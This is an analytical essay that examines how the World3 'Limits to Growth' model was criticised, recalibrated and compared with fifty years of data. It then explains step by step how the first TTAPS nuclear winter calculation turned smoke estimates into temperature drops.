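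The team could also point out that World3, which starts in 1900 and runs forward without corrections, had reproduced history up to 1975 in broad outline. Stuart Bremer, a political scientist who assessed the testing of six world models for *Groping in the dark*, was not much impressed. He noted that the team had judged the fit by eye and had not printed the real figures beside the simulated ones. He also saw an odd, steep fall in the simulated death rate in the middle of the period.

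Bremer wanted modellers to fit a model to one period, such as 1900 to 1940, and then test it on the next without adding new information. He doubted that any existing world model would do well. He also cited a statistician's rule of thumb that a model can credibly predict about one year ahead for every three years of history it can reproduce. By that rule, World3's forecasts should have stopped in 2000, and a forecast for 2100 would have required the model to reproduce history since 1600. Bremer admitted that nobody could prove such a rule, but it gives some idea of how far the team's forecasts went beyond the history that could support them.

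### Small changes and a missing collapse

Critics also argued that the collapse depended on precise parameter values. In the best-known study of this kind, Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) described the model as "very sensitive" to small changes in its parameters. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, cite the study as evidence that the MIT team had to tune some parameters to get their published results.

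The simplified economy used earlier to explain the standard run shows how small changes can have such large effects. While resources are plentiful, yearly investment equals 11.7% of capital and 7.1% wears out, so capital grows by 4.6%. Suppose three numbers each change by a tenth, so that a dollar of output needs $3.30 of capital instead of $3, people consume 47.3% of output instead of 43%, and machines last 12.6 years instead of 14. Investment then falls to 9.4% of capital and wear rises to 7.9%. Growth drops to 1.5%, a third of what it was, because it is the small difference between investment and wear.

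If resource use also grew at 1.5% a year instead of 4%, the stock would fall to 30%, roughly where the decline begins, in about 2055 instead of 2022. Nobody in 1972 knew these three numbers for the whole world to within 10%, so nobody could have known the date to within thirty years. World3's runs end in 2100, so a collapse delayed past that year looks the same on the graph as no collapse.

The team had expected the date to move. Donella Meadows wrote that they called a parameter sensitive only if changing it altered their policy advice. A change that moved the population in 2000 by 25% did not count unless it also made an unstable world stable or turned a helpful policy into a harmful one. They had changed some parameters by a factor of ten or more, and she said estimates of the physical limits could vary that much without affecting the general conclusions. For the starting stock of resources,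 the arithmetic supports this. With output growing at 4% a year and no savings, ten times the resources would last about 118 years instead of 61.

Changes to the growth rate are a harder case. The team could say, with some justification, that a slower-growing economy avoids trouble for longer because slower growth is the cure they recommended. But if the real economy already had those slightly different settings, people would have much more time and the case for stopping growth by 1985 would be weaker, which is a change in policy advice even by the team's own definition.

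She was open about which assumptions she thought were most doubtful and affected the results enough to worry about, including the fixed capital-output ratio and the rule that investment gets whatever is left after other needs, both of which are in the calculation above. By Bremer's account, the World3 group had still done more sensitivity testing than any of the other five groups he assessed.

The Sussex group also tried a more unusual test, running the model backwards in time, and got a past unlike the real one. The two sides disagreed about whether this meant anything, and the modellers had the better case. If factories release 10 units of a pollutant a year and nature removes a tenth of whatever is there, the amount settles at 100. Whether it starts at 50 or at 150, it is within half a unit of 100 after 44 years. Running the calculation backwards therefore turns an error of half a unit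 in the final amount into an error of about 50 units in the starting amount.

Running the same equation backwards magnifies errors. An error of half a unit in today's figure grows to about 50 units when the equation is run back 44 years. A model with many such processes can therefore produce an absurd past from a tiny error in its starting values, even if it works well when run forwards. Starting the model in 1850 and running it forwards to 1900 would have been a fairer test.

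Donella Meadows thought most of the Sussex tests were meaningless, and said they had not changed the team's conclusions. But she wrote that the tests had revealed features of the model the team had not fully understood. She recommended that sponsors give every model to its "strongest ideological enemies" for testing.

### Whose future the model described

The Sussex group thought the disagreement was political as well as technical. They rejected zero growth as an ideal, and worried that talk of a distant apocalypse would distract governments from poverty and pollution that they could deal with now. Marie Jahoda, who chaired the group, feared that the book might paralyse decision-makers whose actions could prove its curves wrong. She also feared that her own group's criticism would encourage people to sit back and relax.

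The critics disagreed about what the MIT team believed. As MacNeil shows, critics complained in one chapter that the team had ruled out better social control as a way to reduce the risk of disaster, while critics in another said the team was stressing the need for political solutions. In a third chapter, critics said the team was not trying to predict the future at all.

The charge of political bias applied to both sides. The geographer David Harvey wrote in 1974 that the two groups' versions of the model differed largely in their pessimism or optimism. MacNeil goes further and argues that the Sussex group demanded precise data from MIT but took continued technical progress on faith. That seems a little harsh, since the Sussex group could point to a long record of past progress, but they did ask for less evidence when the assumption was hopeful. Donella Meadows similarly could explain the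 bitterness of the whole dispute only by supposing that people's willingness to accept high or low limits was tied to their culture, ideology and even personal identity.

Treating the world as a single region was a more specific political problem. World3 divides the world's food and goods by its population, so rich and starving countries get the same average diet. The model cannot show a famine caused by unequal shares, or what would happen if the rich consumed less and the poor more.

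A team at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina, led by Amílcar Herrera, built a model to study that question. They started from the society they wanted, rather than from current trends, and asked whether it was materially possible. That society would be equal, run by all its members and not devoted to consumption. The model had four regions: Latin America, Africa, Asia and the developed countries. For each year, it divided a region's labour and capital among food, housing, education, other consumption and new capital goods in whatever way would most increase life expectancy at birth. The simulation covered 1960 to 2060, with existing policies until 1980 and the new priorities after that.

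In the results that *Groping in the dark* reports, Latin America could meet everyone's basic needs by the early 1990s and Africa by 2008, but Asia could not. It ran short of food after 2000, and its population grew fivefold in 80 years to 7.8 billion. The dates depended on governments adopting the policies, so they were not forecasts. The team were asking what could happen if every decision served the same goal.

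The Bariloche model gave strong support to the view that poverty was a matter of distribution and political choice as well as physical scarcity. It did not test the MIT team's main claim, because it left out resources and pollution. The Bariloche team had concluded in a separate study that neither would be a serious obstacle. They argued, among other things, that people scatter minerals when they use them but do not destroy them. That is true of copper atoms, but collecting scattered copper takes energy and machinery, and the growing effort needed to obtain resources causes the collapse in World3.

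The omission matters because the model still includes a great deal of growth. For Latin America, income per person rises from $372 in 1960 to $5,746 in 2060, and the population grows from 208 million to 759 million. Total output therefore grows about 56-fold, in a society that the model's designers had described as not devoted to consumption. The Bariloche model allowed lasting growth by removing the limits, much as World3 arguably ruled it out by limiting technology.

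It still had practical influence. The International Labour Organization used an expanded version to prepare for its 1976 World Employment Conference. Around that time the project had to leave Argentina for political reasons, and continued in Brazil until 1979.

### The modellers take stock

By the late 1970s there were seven world models, some of them built to refute others. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna set up by scientific organizations from East and West, brought the modellers and some of their critics together. The result was *Groping in the dark*, whose editors listed their own biases at the front.

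The editors concluded from all seven models that there was no known physical or technical reason why the world could not meet everyone's basic needs. They also wrote that population and physical capital could not grow forever on a finite planet, and that nobody had complete information about how much more growth the planet could support. Optimists and pessimists each interpreted the partial information in line with their own outlook.

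The first conclusion is close to Bariloche's and the second to MIT's. Some of the models left out the environment and so could not have contradicted either conclusion, which makes the agreement among them less impressive. The editors also concluded that no set of purely technical changes tested in any of the models was enough to bring about a good future. Boyd and the Sussex group would have disputed that, but their reruns were not among the seven models.

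The participants criticised their own methods more harshly than many of their critics had. They agreed that nobody should expect precise predictions from models of society, that modellers tested their work far too little, and that they represented social and political forces worst, even though these mattered most. Donella Meadows called the lack of proper documentation "a disgrace", and included World3 in the complaint. They disagreed about whether to guess at an important effect that nobody had measured or leave it out.

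They had also learned that the public could misread a hopeful number as easily as a gloomy one. MOIRA's researchers, who had built a Dutch model of world farming, calculated that the earth could in theory grow thirty times as much food as it did. They assumed unlimited fertilizer, fuel and labour, no pests, and no other use for the land. The press reported the thirtyfold figure without these assumptions and ignored the project's main finding, that hunger would triple if current trends continued.

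Edmonds and Gershenson's broader complaint is that the MIT team presented World3, and its critics attacked it, as if it could predict. They describe it as a model of its authors' ideas, useful for illustrating how feedback and delay might cause trouble. They think the critics were somewhat unfair, because the alternatives were no better tested, but that the MIT team's lack of humility invited the attacks. Allen (1975), writing for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had similarly concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their model.

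The complaint is fair about the book's headline, but the team thought World3 was more than "illustrative" and was right about something in the world. In 1982 Donella Meadows still had "great confidence" that the world economy was unstable and that the model showed which kinds of change would steady it. She did not claim that it could predict dates or quantities, or what would happen once a collapse had begun. Finding a wrong population figure therefore didn't refute her claim, but a critic who showed that steady technical progress removed the instability had challenged it directly.

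## World3 compared with fifty years of data

Three of the original team, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and Jørgen Randers, updated World3 in 1992 for a second book, *Beyond the Limits*. They adjusted it using twenty more years of data, for instance by lowering birth rates and the resources needed per unit of output, but the baseline scenario still ended in collapse. Critics and supporters have since checked the model. Economists have looked for signs that scarcity is slowing real growth, and modellers have compared World3's curves with the historical record.

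### How much scarcity slows growth

Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, complained that the new book had "the same cast, plot, lines, and computerized scenery" as the old one. He also identified four conditions, any one of which makes a model like World3 decline if technology does not improve: industry cannot do without some limited resource, farming cannot do without limited land, population grows whenever incomes do, or production always releases a pollutant that becomes catastrophic above a certain level. World3 meets all four.

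Nordhaus then built a small growth model in which technology improves and other inputs can always replace a scarce resource, at a cost. He calculated how fast technology must improve to keep income per person from falling:

required improvement = 0.2 × population growth + 0.1 × share of remaining resources used each year

The 0.2 is the share of income that goes to land and natural resources, and the 0.1 is the share for natural resources alone. If population grows by 1% a year and the world uses 0.5% of its remaining resources each year, technology must improve by 0.25% a year to keep income per person constant. Developed countries had historically managed 1% to 2%. In this model, income per person rises or falls for ever depending on whether technology improves slightly faster or slightly more slowly than 0.25% a year.

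The result depends on easy substitution as much as World3's collapse depends on the lack of it. Nordhaus acknowledged that only evidence could settle the matter, and that prices "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". So he compared the prices of fuels, metals and land in the United States with wages. Relative to wages, coal and oil became at least five times cheaper between 1880 and 1970, and most other resources also became cheaper over the century. But most of these declines stopped around 1970, so the record since the first book was less reassuring.

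Nordhaus also estimated that scarcity would slow growth by 0.31 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2050. Half of this slowdown came from more expensive energy, and the rest from land, minerals, pollution control and climate change. Growth in income per person would drop from 1.6% to 1.29% a year, so the average income in 2050 would be about 2.5 times its 1980 level instead of three times. In the 1992 baseline, as he describes it, industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and then shrinks by about 4% a year, which would leave a fifth of the peak by 2050. Nordhaus called his own figures "extremely tentative", and they leave out deforestation and plagues, among other things. But the slowdown would have to be about five times his estimate before average incomes stopped growing.

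Martin Weitzman, an economist who commented on the paper, thought it probably understated the cost of pollution. Nordhaus had counted what countries spend on cleaning up, but a country can also limit pollution by growing more slowly. Weitzman suggested that the full cost might be two or three times the spending. Tripling Nordhaus's pollution figure raises his total only to about 0.40 points, and Weitzman agreed that such a correction would not reverse the conclusion. He was less sure about the distant future. Economists a century earlier had expected limited land to end growth, and he thought the profession might change its mind just as completely again.

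Robert Stavins, the other commentator, agreed with Nordhaus about minerals and fuels but thought overshoot and collapse could happen to living things. Some species need a minimum population to breed successfully, and once hunters reduce them below it, they die out even if the hunting stops. Passenger pigeons went extinct even though hunters didn't shoot every bird. World3 has no stock of fish or wild animals, so the team left out some of the best real examples of overshoot and collapse.

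### Which scenario the data resemble

Graham Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, made the first detailed comparison of the 1972 curves with later data. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008), he used figures for 1970 to 2000 on population, births, deaths, food, industrial output, services, resources and pollution. He compared them with the standard run, a run with many new technologies, and the stabilized run, and found that the standard run fitted best. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) extended most of the series to 2010 and reached the same conclusion.

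Resource depletion causes the collapse in the standard run, but the resource data are the weakest part of Turner's comparison. Nobody knows how much fossil fuel the ground originally held, so he used two estimates of its total energy, 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules. The fraction remaining follows the standard run under the low estimate and the technology run under the high one.

Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, got a different result in 2021. *Update to limits to growth* compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3, including a run with doubled resources, which Turner had not tested. Herrington counted a scenario as matching a variable if its latest value was within 20% of the data, its change over the last five years was within 50% of the real change, and its typical error over the whole period was below 20%. The technology run was closest,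 or tied for closest, on seven variables, the doubled-resources run on six, the standard run on four and the stabilized run on three. No scenario matched the other two variables.

The ranking is fragile. In the stabilized run, the world adopts small families and limits on industry in 2002, which did not happen, yet the run's latest values are within 22% of every series Herrington used except carbon dioxide. A close fit to those values is therefore weak evidence of which path the real world is on, and the ranking depends mostly on growth over the last five years, which a few new figures can change. Herrington warned in her Harvard thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020, written under her earlier surname), that her result could be "nullified or even reversed" by a few more years of data.

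Her treatment of resources also looks odd. She reports the same curve for the standard and doubled-resources runs because both start at 100% in 1900. But if two worlds use the same amount and one started with twice as much, the fractions should diverge, so that when the first has used 30% of its stock, the second has used only 15%. Resources should distinguish these two runs more clearly than any other variable, but in her comparison they don't distinguish them at all.

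Industrial output is more informative. In the last five years of her data, output per person had roughly stopped growing in the standard run, while both of the real series she used were still rising. Output in the doubled-resources run was also still growing, at almost exactly the same rate as one of the real series. This is some evidence against the standard run's date for the end of growth, and it comes from a researcher sympathetic to the model. The Club of Rome treated World3's scenarios as forecasts in the title of its post publicising her work, *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*.

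### A computer search for better parameters

Turner and Herrington left the model's parameters unchanged, but *Recalibration of limits to growth*, by four researchers in Cologne including Nebel and Kling, changed them to fit the data. It appeared online in November 2023 and in print in 2024.

The researchers took the 2005 edition of World3, chose 35 parameters for a program to adjust, and collected eight data series: population, industrial production, food per person, carbon dioxide, fossil fuel use, education, the United Nations' Human Development Index, and the ecological footprint, a measure of human demand on nature. Most covered about fifty years. The program tried many values for each parameter, starting with a range from half to one and a half times the original. It kept the single change that most reduced the total error between the model and the data, then repeated the search from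 the adjusted model.

The total error fell by 18%, from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272, where zero would be a perfect fit. The fit improved for five of the series, including industrial output and pollution, but got worse for food and resources, and the error for the development index doubled. For food, the typical error in the yearly growth rate was larger than the average growth rate.

The paper lists 21 parameters with new values, including these:

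| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Time to develop land for cities and industry | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 75% | 102% |
| Starting stock of resources | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |

The first row shows the largest relative change in the paper, but its "before" value is probably a mistake. Other versions of World3 use 14 years, and if machines lasted only two years, half of them would wear out every year and the modelled economy could never have grown. Compared with 14 years, the change is about 9%. The fourth row is impossible, since it puts more people in the labour force than there are people of working age. Carbon dioxide, the researchers' measure of pollution, doesn't take 116 years to reach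 the air. The search had no way to reject such values because it only looked for a smaller error.

With the new parameters, the model still overshoots and collapses. Industrial output peaks higher and slightly earlier than in the standard run, in about 2023. Food and population also peak higher, but a few years later. Pollution peaks about fifty years later, near the end of the century, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that peak is higher or lower than before. Nebel and colleagues date the collapse to between 2024 and 2030 and attribute it to resource depletion, but they also write that readers cannot rely on the timing.

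The researchers repeated the search starting from half the original stock of resources, the original stock, and double the original stock. The search settled on different stocks depending on where it started, and the doubled start gave a slightly smaller error than the original one. Fifty years of data were therefore not enough to determine the initial stock, which largely determines the date of collapse. All the versions ended in overshoot and collapse, which the researchers took as a sign that the result is robust. But every version used the same equations, so the runs only show that the result is robust to the changes the researchers made.

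### Why a good fit so far proves little

Like the two versions of the reservoir model, the runs in these comparisons were bound to look alike for most of the period. If resource use grows by 4% a year, extraction costs stay almost flat until about 2009 with the original stock and until about 2026 with twice as much. The size of the stock therefore makes no difference to industrial output until 2009, and Turner's industrial data stopped in 2007, too early to show the effect of a larger stock.

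Many other models would also have fitted the data. Population, food and industrial output all rose fairly steadily after 1970, so a line continuing each trend would have done well. Nordhaus's small model also produces rising incomes, and with his figures they never stop rising. Herrington compared the fit of World3's four scenarios only with one another, and industrial growth ends in all of them, either by collapse or by choice. Her method could therefore have favoured one kind of ending over another, but not continued growth.

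Turner also thought the fit refuted the old objection, which critics had repeated, that small changes in World3's parameters have large effects. He argued that an over-sensitive model could not have matched forty years of data. When he reran the best-known test of this sensitivity, which changes three parameters by 10%, the collapse came later but still came. The rerun is a fair answer to the claim that the collapse depends on exact parameter values. But the match with the data doesn't support the same conclusion, because the years that fit come before the years in which the parameters matter most.

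The comparison also depends on the choice of data, because no real measurement corresponds to World3's single pollutant. Herrington used both carbon dioxide and discarded plastic. By the end of her data, the model's pollution was about two-thirds too high compared with carbon dioxide and a fifth too low compared with plastic. For resources, all three researchers relied mainly on fossil fuels, which leaves out the metals that World3's resource stock also includes.

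Turner accepted that his comparison was "not a complete validation" and tried to check the cause of the collapse directly. He argued that the share of capital needed to obtain resources should roughly equal the energy spent on getting fuel divided by the energy the fuel provides. Published studies suggested that oil returned 10 to 20 units of energy for each unit invested, which gives a share of 5% to 10%. The model's share is 10% when half the resource is left, and he thought about half of conventional oil was left.

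This is better evidence than the fit of the curves because it tests a link in the model, but it tests only the flat part of the cost curve, before costs rise steeply. The later edition's curve stays flat for much longer, and its value at the halfway point would also fall within his range. When Turner ran the model with cheaper extraction, industrial output didn't drop sharply until about 2030, and the fall was steeper.

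The best way to test World3's equations would be to compare it with models that use different ones. Randers did something close to this in 2012, when he used another model to make a forecast for 2052. Herrington describes his result as stagnation around mid-century followed by decline, but not collapse. Researchers marked the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth* with another model, Earth4All, which divides the world into regions and includes inequality and social tension. According to Nebel and colleagues, its developers no longer focus on scenarios with sharp declines. In the more pessimistic of its two scenarios, well-being gradually falls as climate damage and social tension increase. These models aren't necessarily better than World3, but they suggest that the sharp collapse depends on World3's structure, which recalibration can't test.

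### How the dated claims have fared

World3's supporters have attached dates to its collapse several times, and some of these dates have now passed.

| Source | Event in the model | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 baseline, as Nordhaus reports it | Food per person peaks in 1994, then falls 40% in thirty years | It was still rising slowly in 2010 |
| Turner, on the standard run | Industrial output per person falls steeply from about 2015 | Researchers saw no turning point in world industrial production by 2023 |
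| Turner, on the standard run | The death rate rises from 2020 | It rose in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic |
| Turner, on the standard run | Population falls from about 2030 | Not yet due |
| Nebel and colleagues | Collapse between 2024 and 2030 | No slump in car sales by the end of 2025 |

The economist John Quiggin noticed the second of these claims at once and, in *Is global collapse imminent?* (2014), called 2015 "a pretty big call" because it was less than four months away. He reposted the piece in September 2015 to reopen the discussion. Turner had suggested that the 2008 financial crisis might be an early sign of the collapse, but Nebel and colleagues later found only slower industrial growth.

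World3's prediction of a rising death rate came true in 2020, but for the wrong reason. In the standard run, the rate rises because food and health services are failing. A new virus caused the 2020 rise, and World3 does not model epidemics. A simple tally of hits and misses would still count the prediction as a success.

Supporters also disagree about when the standard run reaches its peak. Turner dated the start of industrial decline to 2015, while a commentary on the website Resilience dated it to the mid-2020s. Berndt Warm, who has rerun the recalibrated model, reads the peak as 2010 in the 1972 book and about 2018 in the technical volume that followed. Some of these differences come from different editions of the model, but the range of dates makes it easy to find a version whose date has not yet passed.

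The most direct check of the recalibration is Warm (2026), *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a guest post on a blog sympathetic to the model. Warm entered the new parameters and got the same curves, with industrial output collapsing in 2025 or earlier. "However, this slump did not occur," he wrote. By his figures, world vehicle production in 2025 was close to its 2017 peak, and crude oil production in August 2025 almost equalled its November 2018 record.

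Warm suspected that the pandemic had distorted the data for 2020 to 2022. He raised the starting stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units so that industrial output would follow vehicle production, which again puts the peak at about the present. The pandemic is a reasonable explanation, but Warm adjusted one number to fit data on one product after the predicted slump failed to appear, and a larger stock will always postpone the peak. He also pointed out that World3's equations leave out renewable energy, an omission that a larger stock of resources does not correct.

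Warm says vehicle production between 2026 and 2028 should show which of the three stocks he tried fits best. World industrial output per person would be a better measure, but it can fall in a recession, so one bad year would not be enough to show a lasting decline. If output per person is higher in 2030 than it was in 2023, both the standard run and the recalibrated version will have failed. Warm puts the industrial peak of the doubled-resources run at about 2035, so continued growth until 2040 would count against that run too. Distinguishing the doubled-resources run from the technology run would take longer, because they differ mainly in how steeply output falls after the peak.

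Even then, someone could defend the model by assuming a still larger stock of resources, so it would be more useful to test the cause of a decline than to set another date for it. In the simplified economy used earlier, growth stops when obtaining resources takes about 42% of all capital. By Turner's conversion, that corresponds to a return of about 2.4 units of energy for each unit invested, compared with 10 to 20 in the studies he used. If output fell while the return was still ten, depletion as World3 describes it would not be the cause. If the return were already down to three or four and still falling, the model's supporters would have a strong case, even if industry were still growing.

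## How the first nuclear winter calculation worked

The first nuclear winter calculation was closer to a single chain of steps than World3, which has about 150 equations that act on one another. Researchers started with a list of bombs, then estimated how much smoke their fires would make, how much sunlight that smoke would block, and finally the temperature of the ground. Smoke had received little attention in earlier studies of nuclear war.

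### Noticing the smoke

In 1975 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a nuclear war might throw up as much dust and smoke as a large volcanic eruption. Scientists thought such eruptions had cooled the earth by a degree or so for a year or two, so the cooling seemed a minor problem compared with the war's other effects. The panel also warned of temporary damage to the ozone layer.

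Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, reviewed the panel's report in 1981. He had shown in the early 1970s how aircraft emissions could destroy ozone, and had recently collected smoke from burning forests in Brazil. According to *Wintry Doom* (2022), the American Institute of Physics' history of the idea, he worried that the panel had concentrated on dust without fully accounting for smoke from forests and industrial centres. His co-author John Birks described how they came to the work in "Supersonic airliners, ozone, and wildfire smoke" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

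Crutzen and Birks (1982), in *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War*, calculated that smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99%. They based their estimate on a million square kilometres of burning forest, and suggested that cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke. Robock and colleagues (2023) point out that Crutzen and Birks did not say whether the smoke would cool or warm the surface. The answer was not obvious, because a thin layer of smoke near the ground can warm it slightly, but there was some evidence for cooling. In 1950 smoke from a forest fire in western Canada spread across the continent, and a few days later Washington, DC was several degrees cooler than forecast.

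The five TTAPS scientists had already been studying dust. In 1971 the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived at Mars during a global dust storm, and Sagan and his colleagues saw that the dust had warmed the air and cooled the ground. Pollack, Toon and Sagan then calculated how much the earth should cool after volcanic eruptions. Their answers, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. Turco had helped build a computer model of a hazy atmosphere for research on the extinction of the dinosaurs. When the group heard about Crutzen and Birks's work, they added smoke to their study of nuclear war.

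The calculation of how particles affect temperature had therefore passed some tests, though on Earth only for small changes. Nobody had tested the calculation of how much smoke the bombs would produce.

### From warheads to smoke

The TTAPS baseline case was a war of 5,000 megatons, with 10,400 explosions. A fifth of the explosive power fell on cities and industry, and the rest on military targets. The team calculated the smoke from each kind of land by multiplying four numbers:

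smoke = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × share of fuel that becomes smoke × share left after rain

Barbara Levi and Tony Rothman, two physicists who reviewed the theory for Physics Today in 1985, set out the values:

| | Forests | City centres | Rest of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Share of fuel that becomes fine smoke | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
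| Share left after rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (Tg) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

A teragram (Tg) is a million metric tons. In the last column, 228,000 km² at 15 kg per square metre comes to 3,420 Tg of fuel. If 4.5% of that becomes smoke, the fires release 154 Tg, and rain removes a quarter of it. The three columns add up to 210 Tg, and slow, smouldering fires bring the total to about 225 Tg. Climate modellers call the amount, kind and height of the smoke the source term, because they feed it into the model of the atmosphere.

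The choice of war scenario was a judgement. In his Foreign Affairs article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) defended assuming a very large war on the grounds that most military planners thought a small one would be almost impossible to contain.

The area burned by each bomb had the best evidence behind it. TTAPS assumed 250 km² per megaton. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986), an international review whose authors included two of the TTAPS team, reported that the fires at Hiroshima and Nagasaki had burned the equivalent of 300 to 1,200 km² per megaton. The TTAPS figure was therefore cautious for a single bomb. But several bombs may hit the same city, and a second one cannot burn what the first has already burned. Levi and Rothman cited an estimate of 60 warheads for Moscow alone, and thought overlap might reduce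 the burned area outside city centres to 57,000 km². They called the TTAPS total for cities "a very improbable case", because reaching it would probably require both alliances to set out to burn nearly all of each other's cities.

The forest figure was a rough estimate. A detailed study in 1985 found that a 4,100-megaton attack away from cities would burn at most 70,000 km² of forest. Using that figure, with no other changes, would cut the smoke in the table from 210 Tg to about 140 Tg.

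Researchers estimated the fuel in cities from a few surveys of American buildings and assumptions about how tall and how close together buildings are. The evidence on smoke was worse. Many large cities burned in the Second World War, but Pittock and colleagues found no measurements of how much smoke came from Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Researchers relied mainly on small laboratory fires, in which between about 0.1% and 16.5% of the wood became smoke, depending on how it burned. They had almost no evidence about how much of the smoke rain would wash out immediately. "Black rain" fell on Hiroshima, so rain removed some of it, but the 25% and 50% that TTAPS used were assumptions.

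Errors in a chain like this multiply. If each of the four numbers is 1.8 times too high, which would not be surprising for any of them, the total is about ten times too high. The numbers could also be too low, or their errors could partly cancel out. When Levi and Rothman combined their own ranges for all the numbers, they got a total of between 4 and 318 Tg of smoke.

Toon was still presenting almost the same steps in October 2026. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for his lecture at Stanford University, lists targets, fuel loads, ignition, smoke production and rainout as topics.

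### How smoke dims the sun

The next step uses standard physics. Optical depth measures how strongly a layer of smoke dims sunlight, and for absorption it is a simple product:

optical depth = grams of smoke above each square metre × square metres of light absorbed by each gram

share of direct sunlight that gets through = e^(−optical depth)

If a war puts 150 Tg of smoke into the air and the smoke spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere's 255 million km², there are about 0.6 grams above each square metre. If each gram absorbs as much light as a black disc of 5 square metres would, the optical depth is about 3, and 5% of the light from an overhead sun gets through, leaving the ground in deep gloom. With a tenth of the smoke, the optical depth is 0.3 and 75% of the light gets through, as on a hazy day.

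Five square metres per gram is at the top of the usual range of 2 to 5, which depends mostly on what burns. Oil makes blacker smoke than wood does. By Levi and Rothman's account TTAPS used 2, which makes the same smoke considerably less dark:

| Smoke | Light that gets through at 2 m² per gram | At 5 m² per gram |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Tg | 89% | 75% |
| 50 Tg | 68% | 38% |
| 150 Tg | 31% | 5% |
| 225 Tg | 17% | 1% |

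TTAPS nevertheless reported that daylight in the baseline case fell to a few percent of normal. One reason is that the sun is rarely overhead. When it is 30° above the horizon, its light passes through twice as much smoke, so the 17% in the last row becomes 3%. Another is that smoke scatters some light back to space as well as absorbing it.

Because the relationship is exponential, the effect of an error in the source term depends on the amount of smoke. If a war produced 225 Tg of very black smoke, an estimate of 150 Tg would be wrong by a third, but the ground would be dark either way. Between about 15 and 150 Tg, however, the predicted effect changes from modest dimming to near night, and the plausible estimates covered that whole range. Even a perfect model of the atmosphere could not make up for this uncertainty, because it would still give a mild result for 15 Tg and a disaster for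 150 Tg.

### From darkness to cold

The atmosphere normally lets sunlight in and traps some of the heat the ground gives off. Soot, by contrast, absorbs sunlight but lets most of the ground's heat escape. Levi and Rothman showed how much the soot's height matters with a deliberately crude model, in which the smoke blocks all sunlight and the greenhouse gases form a single layer.

On average, 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the earth. Without smoke, 30% is reflected and the ground absorbs the other 238 watts. The greenhouse layer sends half of the heat it absorbs back down, so the ground has to give off 476 watts to stay in balance, which takes a temperature of 30 °C. (The real average is about 15 °C, partly because rising air also carries heat away from the ground.) If smoke lies above the greenhouse gases, it absorbs all 340 watts and sends half to space and half down.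 The ground then gives off only 170 watts, at a temperature of −39 °C. If the same smoke lies below the greenhouse gases, they still trap heat, and the ground is at 9 °C.

Those temperatures shouldn't be taken literally, but the direction of the effect is the same in more realistic models. In one test the surface cooled by 32 °C when smoke was spread evenly through the lowest 10 km of the air, and by 22 °C when more of it stayed near the ground. Smoke from an ordinary city fire might rise 1 to 7 km. A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, can send smoke higher. The plume over Hamburg in the Second World War reached an estimated 13 km. TTAPS assumed that firestorms would form in the inner 5% of each city's area. Studies still conflict over whether large amounts of soot would rise so high, according to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect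 Climate?*.

Smoke also lasts longer at greater heights. Rain and settling normally clear small soot particles from the lower air within about a week and from the upper part of the weather layer in one or two weeks, but fine particles in the stratosphere, above about 13 km, can stay for more than a year. If particles stay up for a week on average, 5% of the smoke is left after three weeks, compared with half if they stay up for a month. The evidence for these removal rates came from a normal atmosphere, and a smoky one might produce much less rain.

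TTAPS combined all this in a one-dimensional model, which represents the whole hemisphere as a single vertical column of air. It calculates how sunlight passes down through the column, how heat radiates back up, and how rising air carries heat between layers. The smoke starts evenly spread across the hemisphere and gradually falls out of the air.

A single column has no winds to carry smoke, so it cannot show that some regions would at first have been darker than the average and others clear. It also has no oceans, so the main results describe a planet made entirely of land. Water holds a great deal of heat, and when the team also ran the model with an ocean surface, they estimated that temperatures would drop about 30% less in the middle of continents and 70% less near coasts. A fall of 35 °C would become about 25 °C inland and 10 °C near the coast.

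The column also averages over all latitudes and seasons, so it gives the same result for a war in July as for one in January. Sagan wrote in the magazine Parade that the frost would last for months "even for a summer war", but the model supported this only indirectly.

Sagan acknowledged the 30% correction in Foreign Affairs but left it out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out a correction in the other direction. Hot smoke above cold ground would make the air unusually still, so the smoke might stay up much longer than the model assumed. It is reasonable to plan for the worse case when billions of lives are at stake, but the −25 °C figure includes neither correction, and estimating the most likely temperature requires both.

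### The two wars that people remembered

In the baseline case, inland temperatures dropped to about −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months. Levi and Rothman describe a fall of about 30 °C within 20 days, with temperatures still below normal a year later.

Other runs separated the effects of smoke and dust. With dust alone, the temperature fell by at most 7 °C but was still several degrees below normal after 300 days. When all the bombs exploded in the air and raised no dust, the temperature recovered faster than in the baseline. The smoke therefore caused the extreme cold, and the dust prolonged the cooling because much of it was in the stratosphere. The worst of the five cases in Sagan's article, a 10,000-megaton war with unfavourable but plausible parameter values, cut daylight to 0.1% of normal.

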